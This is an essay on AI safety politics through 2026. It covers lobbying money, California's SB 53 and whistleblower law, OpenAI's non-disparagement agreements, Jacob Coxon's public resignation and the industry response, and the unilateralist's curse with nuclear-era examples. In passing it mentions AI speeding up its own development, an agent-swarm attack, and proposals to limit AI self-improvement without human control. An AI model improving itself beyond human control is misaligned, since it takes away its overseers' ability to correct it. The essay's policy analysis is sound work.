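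The industry group Leading the Future may have targeted Bores to frighten other legislators. If so, the tactic failed in Illinois, where about six months later every House member who voted supported a law with an audit requirement that New York's law lacks. OpenAI's support for the bill made it safer to vote for.

Meta put $65 million into its own campaign and then withdrew $25 million, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He took this as a sign that power was shifting towards supporters of regulation, though Meta may instead have decided that the money was doing little good.

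Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the AI industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. But it found little sign that AI had decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

That doubt is reasonable, since Hindustan Times reported that industry groups had mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and had sometimes cancelled each other out. A group that backs likely winners can have an impressive record without changing any results. The same caution applies to the pro-safety groups, since a national swing to the Democrats would have elected many of their candidates anyway.

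Local votes on AI were also seldom about extinction. In Chandler, Arizona, for example, the city council unanimously rejected a data centre in December 2025 after residents raised concerns about electricity bills and water. Such opposition may help candidates who favour regulation, but it is not a demand that they prevent a catastrophe.

Transformer wrote that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign any such law, and in September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

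### Allies from left and right

Because power is divided, advocates need support from both parties. The Future of Life Institute brought people from the left and right together at a closed meeting in New Orleans. Privacy can help opponents talk frankly, as at Pugwash, but outsiders must then rely on the participants' account of what they agreed. The institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington is easier to assess because politicians spoke there in public.

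Humans First tried to build a similar alliance among ordinary citizens. In March 2026 it held a meeting for dozens of New Yorkers. The speakers included an associate of Steve Bannon, and a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement helped organise it. A month later the group relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organise the 6 January 2021 rally. Kremer said that left and right worked too differently to share an organisation. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

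Critics accused Humans First of astroturfing, or presenting an organised, funded campaign as a spontaneous popular one. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is Dustin Moskovitz. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said campaigners had repackaged an old idea to sell regulation to the right.

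Kremer replied that Humans First was already independent when she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he had not funded the Center for AI Safety for several years. She said she became involved because of reports of chatbots manipulating children and helping people harm themselves.

Her answer covers who funds the group now, but not who started it. The group's origins alone do not prove astroturfing, since Bannon and other signatories are well-known figures with views of their own, and Bannon had already signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The charge would be much stronger if the group had hidden its founders or current donors from the people it was recruiting. Publishing a full list of donors would let conservatives judge for themselves.

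## What happens when insiders warn the public openly?

Employees of a frontier developer see how its new models behave before release and hear what senior researchers say in private. An employee who becomes alarmed can object to a manager, go to the board, report to a regulator or legislator, resign, or speak publicly. All of these steps are lawful if the employee keeps the company's legitimate secrets, but some have much stronger legal protection than others.

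### What protects an employee who speaks up

| Step | Protection in California, home to most American frontier developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a manager | SB 53 protects some safety staff | The manager may do nothing |
| Going to the board | Large developers must pass internal reports to directors every quarter | Directors may side with management |
| Reporting to a regulator | SB 53 protects some safety staff, and general state law protects anyone who reports suspected lawbreaking | The regulator may have no power over a danger that is legal |
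| Telling a legislator | State law covers evidence of lawbreaking given to an official inquiry; a proposed federal law would cover reports of danger to Congress | The federal law is only a bill |
| Resigning | Anyone may leave | The employee loses access and any shares not yet earned |
| Speaking publicly | No protection specific to AI | The company may dismiss the speaker, or sue over a broken contract |

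SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

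These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude contractors and may exclude engineers who train models. They cover reports to officials and colleagues but not to journalists or the public.

Dangers that break no law are the hardest to report. Most whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, and no law forbids a company to build superintelligence. SB 53 also covers some lawful conduct, but the danger must be specific, which is hard to show for a model that doesn't exist yet.

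Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would cover more people, protecting contractors as well as employees. They could report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law, and no contract could remove that right. Congress has not passed the bill, which also would not protect someone who posted a warning publicly.

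Raising concerns internally can be risky without such protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave board members a memo criticising the company's security, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot verify either account because the evidence is inside the company.

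### OpenAI's agreements and the "right to warn"

A company can also silence people after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times put the shares he was prepared to lose at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth.

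Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from the promise. That July, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to federal officials. The same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had barred criticism and said it would not enforce those terms.

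This is a clear case of public criticism changing a company's conduct, because the reversal came within days and addressed exactly what the article described. But OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the threat, which it could hardly defend, and would lose far more by agreeing to slow down its main business.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection does little for people who warn about risks that are not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff voice concerns openly if they protected trade secrets, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate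 against anyone who published confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

SB 53 later met part of these demands by including an anonymous reporting channel and limits on contracts. The letter's signatories deserve some credit, since legislative staff had quoted them when analysing SB 1047, the earlier California bill. But that bill already had whistleblower clauses, so California might have protected AI employees without the letter.

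Companies and legislators have more reason to resist the signatories' last demand, because it would let an employee decide when the other routes had failed, and confidential details about a dangerous model might help someone misuse it. Two years later, an employee warned the public without publishing any confidential details.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On the evening of 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months.

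Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else. He thought American companies could agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a worldwide race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

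The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later gave a figure above 125 million. Fewer people than that saw it, since one person can view a thread several times, but hardly any other warning about AI had spread so far so quickly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), replied the same evening that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He added that the risk from present models was low. Solender reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

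### How companies and politicians responded

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Raw Story's *House members beg Mike Johnson to cancel lengthy recess* (2026) describes a letter urging the Speaker to keep the House in Washington until it passed safeguards. Some politicians were unmoved, including the senior Democrat on one committee, who told Solender anonymously that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

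Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman also promised to give evaluators access, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

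The Indian Express reports that President Trump had already said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about losing to China. On 14 September he called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". He also posted that the only safeguard AI needed was a "strong" president.

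House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to cancel the recess. Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* reports that he cited a bipartisan task force's 273-page report from December 2024, then said Congress could not yet turn it into law because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like". Johnson sent members home on 16 September, a day early, until after the November elections. According to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms*, the House still expected to vote on protecting consumers from data centres' energy costs before leaving. Voters were already complaining about their electricity bills, which may explain the planned vote.

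Speaker Johnson argued that companies wanting to slow down should simply do so. But Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

### What did the resignation change?

Much of what politicians and executives proposed that week predated the thread. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) lists several earlier calls for restraint. The table compares the position before the thread with the position by early December, including the changes Amodei reported in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

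| | Before 8 September | New by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development, and Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, and Amodei, had asked the government to help pace AI | Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to admit them |
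| Congress | Members had introduced bills on audits and shutdown, and announced one to ban superintelligence | More members supported action, but no federal law on frontier AI had passed |
| White House | A voluntary security review of advanced models before release had begun in August | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's, and the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

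The thread's most plausible effect was on public attention. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August with similar fears, but the rush in Congress began only after Coxon posted. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed people in July, but many politicians had still not taken up the issue before the thread. Coxon's bluntness, Hubinger's immediate agreement and advance coverage in the Wall Street Journal probably all helped the thread get attention.

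The evidence that the thread changed the companies' plans is weaker. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* also attributes the leaders' agreement partly to evidence from real incidents. Coxon himself wrote that the attack had made an agreement between American companies more feasible.

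Anthropic had other reasons to respond within days. Several employees had publicly agreed with Coxon, who had just resigned, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The resignation therefore probably brought the announcement forward, and may have made Anthropic more willing to let evaluators in immediately. Without internal drafts or testimony from people involved, nobody can say how much it affected either.

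Embedded evaluators are the most concrete change, but they don't themselves slow development. They could make a slowdown possible, since companies are more likely to keep an agreement if outsiders can check that rivals are keeping it too. Amodei proposed in November that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit AI's ability to improve itself without human control, and control the pace of the most advanced development. But he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and so rejected the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be necessary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that even the standard Anthropic wants others to match is "woefully inadequate".

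Coxon has become more sceptical too. In November he said that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down", and that they do this to keep staff from leaving en masse, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The federal government had also done less than the reaction in September suggested it might.

### Was the warning orchestrated?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science council, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The presenters of *All-In*, the technology podcast he co-hosts, spent much of their next episode describing the reaction as a campaign by "doomers". The conservative newsletter Amuse on X makes this case in the most detail.

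The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so someone must have briefed the paper. Within 15 minutes of the thread going up, three professional advocates had shared it: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended grants of $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for AI Futures in 2025. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large investment round.

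Coxon told an interviewer that he had not worked with anyone. In a fuller account to the Wall Street Journal, he said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Seeking advice suggests some preparation, and the timing of the newspaper story suggests more. But people who announce a resignation often speak to a reporter first, and advocates have an obvious reason to share news that supports them. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and it does not rely on Sacks's suggestion that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave.

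Tallinn's funding also fits the theory poorly. If it had made the groups loyal to Anthropic, they would hardly have spread an accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives. The critics still argue that Anthropic stood to gain, because leading companies could use public alarm to obtain rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. They also worry about open models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot recall a downloaded model, so a rule requiring them to withdraw dangerous models could amount to a ban on open models.

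Legislators should take that argument seriously whether or not anyone coordinated the thread. It is relevant to how they write the rules, such as which models to cover, but not to whether Coxon was honest. Sacks also has political interests. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Sacks has backed an election effort of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI policy and punish candidates who favour tougher rules.

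In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says it is irrelevant whether the reaction was orchestrated. That is true of whether superintelligence is dangerous, but if several groups had agreed in advance to promote the thread, their posts would be poor evidence that alarm was spreading on its own. Hubinger's reply is harder to dismiss, because he still worked for the company and put a number on his own fears.

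Sacks also complained, largely correctly, that Coxon had offered a forecast instead of evidence of misconduct. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć* reports that he told CNN current models could not cause extinction. Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, unlike Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a classified history of the Vietnam War. SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon, because he worked on training models, reported no specific danger and spoke to the public.

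Any warning about extinction has to be a forecast, but others could check Coxon's claim that many people building AI privately fear extinction. Hubinger and Marks supported him, though neither could speak for everyone. Company heads had already signed a statement about extinction in 2023, so Coxon mainly added a vivid account of how people with such fears justify continuing their work. Officials who want to know how likely the danger is still need the technical evidence, much of which only the companies have.

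### Should worried staff leave or stay?

A month after Coxon's thread, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI outside the big companies. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had just quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

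Leaving a company lets people speak more freely and deprives it of skills it needs. Leaving can also make their warnings more credible. Coxon, for example, gave up Anthropic shares he would have earned in another two months. But he kept his OpenAI shares, and when a Stanford professor pressed him in November, he called them "blood money" and said he liked the money. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, though someone who owns OpenAI shares has no obvious financial reason to accuse the company of recklessness.

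Another argument for leaving is that safety researchers who stay lend respectability to work they consider reckless. If they also say nothing, politicians may assume the experts have the problem under control. Someone who leaves without giving reasons, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, may have little influence.

Employees who stay can study the most advanced models, argue for delays and notice when a company breaks its promises. If every cautious person left, less cautious people would make the company's decisions. Hubinger also showed that an employee can warn the public without resigning, at least at a company that tolerates it. But an employee whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften the next warning, and the public can't easily tell when that has happened.

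Staff have more power while they might still leave than after they have gone. Amodei writes that companies become more interested in adopting a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say that it attracted them to Anthropic. If Coxon is right that executives talk about slowing down in order to keep their employees, the threat of departures is already affecting at least what they say. A group that promised to resign unless its employer met a specific condition might achieve more than the same people leaving one by one. Its members would have to be willing to resign, though, because the company might refuse.

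Whether to leave also depends on the job. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so he stopped contributing to what he feared when he left, although Anthropic could hire someone else. A safety researcher who leaves stops doing work that might reduce the danger. Benton and Josh Engels, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, took a third option and joined the independent evaluator METR. Amodei named METR as the kind of group whose staff could work as embedded evaluators. Such evaluators might see much of what employees see without depending on the company for their careers, but for now companies admit them voluntarily.

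Coxon himself said in November that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back.

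## Why can well-meant action taken alone do harm?

Coxon asked friends for advice before resigning, but needed nobody's agreement to warn the public. Colleagues with the same fears could have posted a similar warning earlier but didn't. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain that if any one of several people can make something happen, it will happen too often, even when all of them are careful and want only what is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

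In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The most optimistic member has then decided for the whole group.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

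Suppose N people can each take a harmful step, whose true value to the world, V, is below zero. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

A person wrongly acts only if the error is bigger than −V, which is a positive number because V is negative. Each person therefore holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is what remains:

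1 − F(−V)^N

For example, let V be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error, and F(1) is 0.841. The last column of the table gives the chance of the opposite mistake, in which everyone holds back from a step that would do an equal amount of good.

| People able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step | Chance that nobody takes the beneficial step |
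|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | Almost zero |

Each person in this example misjudges a harmful step 15.9 per cent of the time and a beneficial one equally often, so no individual is biased. The bias comes from letting any one of them decide. Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to move further above it.

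The result also depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors. If V were −3, the chance that at least one of twenty people would act would be only 2.7 per cent, because hardly anyone would make such a large error. The curse is therefore mainly a problem when the decision is close or when people's judgement is very unreliable. Researchers in the field admit that judgement about existential risk is unreliable.

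### What it means to be the only one willing

A person can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Suppose you think a step would do good, but you don't know what the others have decided. If one of them will act anyway, your choice changes nothing. It matters only if all the others have decided against acting, and their restraint is then evidence that you have overestimated the benefits. A careful person therefore estimates what the step is worth on the assumption that nobody else is willing to take it.

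Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people. They assume that the true values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors in estimating them vary by the same amount. One person alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. In the example where V is −1, four people using that threshold would take the harmful step 8.8 per cent of the time, instead of 49.9 per cent if they acted on any estimate above zero. But they would also miss an equally beneficial step 6 per cent of the time, where they would otherwise almost never miss it.

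*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if everyone treats the others' silence as bad news, everyone stays silent whatever they privately think. Their silence then reveals nothing, so each person has a reason to trust their own judgement again. Game theorists solve this by having people with a favourable impression act at random some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each should act on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, the chance that someone takes a harmful step then falls from nearly 99 per cent to 43 per cent, but there is an 18 per cent chance that nobody takes a beneficial one. So even rational people will often make mistakes if they cannot consult each other.

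Real people seem to be less careful than that. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games for money. Participants often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Insiders deciding what to do about an extinction risk may be such a group, so they may need less extra caution than the mathematics suggests.

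### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

One remedy is for everyone who could act to share what they know and discuss it. This can be slow, and people may not know who else is in the same position. If the action is revealing a dangerous secret, telling the others may already do the damage. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

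Another is for each person to adjust their own estimate, as in the calculations above. Few people can do this well, because they would need to know how many others could act and how reliable everyone's judgement is, and most real benefits and harms are hard to express as numbers.

The remaining option is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping your own opinion but letting the group decide. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because it leaves one decision-maker whose errors are as likely to favour caution as action. Nobody would accept that rule, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest better ones. People could follow existing laws and customs where general obedience would solve the problem, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they can't hold one. In the example, a majority of five voters would approve the harmful step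 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one would take it if each could act alone.

Where no suitable rule exists, people can create one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the biologists who stopped certain DNA experiments in 1974 until they could agree on safety rules at Asilomar.

Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to act can vote, two people out of three might approve something that millions of others would have to live with. The vote would also favour enthusiasts, because it would exclude people who could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to. But outsiders may lack information that nobody can safely give them. The choice of voters can determine the result. For example, Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the secret history of the Vietnam War, while the public might have voted for it.

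### Nuclear secrets in 1939 and 1979

Bostrom and colleagues use Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. Early in 1939, while working in Poland, Rotblat discovered that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which meant a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. Rotblat (1985) recalled that his "first reflex" was to put the idea out of his mind. But he worried that other scientists, especially Germans, might not share his scruples, as he explained in an interview held by the National Security Archive.

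Rotblat kept the idea to himself until after the war began. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, he raised it in November 1939 with James Chadwick, who was supervising his work in Liverpool. Three days later Chadwick agreed to start secret research and gave him two assistants. Their experiments contributed to the British MAUD committee's 1941 report.

Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project, but this overstates his role. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that the physicist George Thomson had decided to warn the British government that spring, months before Rotblat spoke to Chadwick. Rotblat did come to think he had misjudged the value of a British bomb. He had expected it to deter Hitler, but according to the biographical page *Joseph Rotblat*, he later concluded that Hitler would have used such weapons whatever the consequences.

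Thomson was reacting to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, whose conduct fits the theory better than Rotblat's. In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results about chain reactions. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, then in New York, thought secrecy was wrong, but said he would accept the majority's decision because "after all this is a democracy". A laboratory in Washington, several leading British physicists and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, but Joliot's team did not.

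Joliot and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away and that other laboratories would not keep the agreement. They also feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had led them to believe that Americans had already published the key result. Szilard corrected the mistake by cable, but they published anyway. Their article of 22 April 1939 estimated how many neutrons each split uranium atom released. Within weeks, scientists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments, and Szilard's plan had failed.

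The French team's decision to publish shows that discussion can fail even between people who respect each other and fear the same enemy. It is less clear whether publication did more harm than good, because it alerted Britain as well as Germany, and the German effort failed.

The 2016 paper's other nuclear example concerns the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build hydrogen bombs, but thought undermining the secrecy was worth that risk.

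Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish. The case also fits their model imperfectly. The four governments had a selfish reason for silence, since each was safer and more powerful if few others had the weapon. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that publication would be bad for humanity.

The outcome is much clearer in their example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. In 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same, but one was enough, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

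### When other people's restraint proves little

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, but colleagues often read the same reports and trust the same experts. If all their errors were identical, the chance that at least one person would take the harmful step would stay at 15.9 per cent, however many people there were. If half of the variation in each person's error came from a shared source, the chance for a group of twenty would be about 65 per cent instead of 96.8. In a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that people's information is often not independent, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex.

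Shared errors also make a majority's view less informative. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from the same guru. Anyone who disagrees with them is in effect disagreeing with one person. Many people in the existential-risk community have likewise learned from the same few books and institutions. A dissenter who reached a different view from independent evidence should therefore defer to such a majority less than its size suggests. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming their own views but relying on many different ones when they make an important choice.

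Other people may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the common good. They may fear losing their jobs, own shares in the company, or have taken part in the conduct that a disclosure would reveal. Staff who left OpenAI before mid-2024 risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company, so their silence was weak evidence that they saw no danger. A potential whistleblower should therefore consider what colleagues believe, which may be very different from what they are willing to say. But people can easily dismiss everyone who disagrees with them as a coward, so a whistleblower should have some evidence that fear or self-interest explains colleagues' silence before discounting it.

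Fear of a rival can cause harmful unilateral action even without random errors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build AI with human-level general abilities. If each trusts its own safety work more than the other's, a greater fear of catastrophe gives each a stronger reason to go first. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, though the cause is different. People in the original model would stop if they knew the truth about V, but these developers might race even if they agreed how bad a catastrophe would be. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who reasoned in much the same way.

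The curse can prevent good actions too. If a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Real vetoes often reflect national interests as well, but if all five members cared only about the common good and a resolution had a value of +1, the same formula gives a 57.8 per cent chance that at least one would wrongly block it. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore replace too much action with too little, which is why a majority vote works better than giving everyone a veto.

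### Has acting alone usually done good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if people had followed their principle in the past, because dissidents and visionaries often began what people now regard as progress. In the 2013 version they also admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church, and called this embarrassing.

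"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may have suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Or humanity may have been lucky, since many of these mavericks were in effect making the same bet on science, and it paid off. If it was luck, people should follow the paper's principle of conformity now, but if strong pressure to conform still exists, following it could make matters worse.

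*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that pressure to conform still exists, because dissenters face punishments ranging from imprisonment to lost funding and most people are already inclined to go along with friends and colleagues. The post cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It also says that where caution really matters, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harm and well-meaning individuals play only a minor part.

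The pressure to conform is real, but these examples are weak evidence against the curse. Tubman and Schindler defied people whose goals were the opposite of theirs, so the model does not apply to them. Hospitals could have tried hand-washing and stopped if it failed. The claim about weapons also does not fit what happened in 1939. Joliot's team failed to foresee how soon a bomb could be built, and their article helped start government research in at least two countries.

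A good record in other fields would also offer little reassurance if one failure could be permanent. A hundred successful rebels in science or politics may make up for many failed ones, but nobody could make up for a unilateral mistake that caused human extinction. Some of the post's commenters argue that new technology gives individuals more power to do irreversible damage. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions. That is a fair warning against assuming the present is special, but engineered viruses can spread around the world in a way that earlier inventions such as the printing press could not.

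Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often controls the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further development, because later tests exist to catch dangers. Entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people reject will usually fail, but society benefits from the few who succeed. International negotiations make countries share information and give most of them a say.

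Armstrong thinks people need to worry about the curse mainly where such safeguards are missing. He lists small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and writes that future AI involves all three. The laws passed since 2025 have improved regulation somewhat, but they mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own plans. A company that wrongly concludes its new model is safe can still release it without anyone else's agreement.

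### Why open campaigners face the same problem

Campaigners can fall victim to the curse without hiding anything or breaking any law. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten groups that campaign to protect AI systems from mistreatment, in case some of those systems can suffer. Each group has a 90 per cent chance of correctly judging whether it is too early to make this a national political issue. If it is too early, the chance that all ten will wait is only about 35 per cent. If asking each other to look for flaws in their plans raised each group's reliability to 97 per cent, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent.

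In the same way, one group's clumsy lobbying about extinction could turn a political party against the whole cause, which would also hurt the groups that had advised patience. ControlAI took this kind of risk when it ignored experts' advice not to mention extinction to politicians, though many politicians proved willing to listen. It could have consulted other groups and still gone ahead if their objections turned out to be weak.

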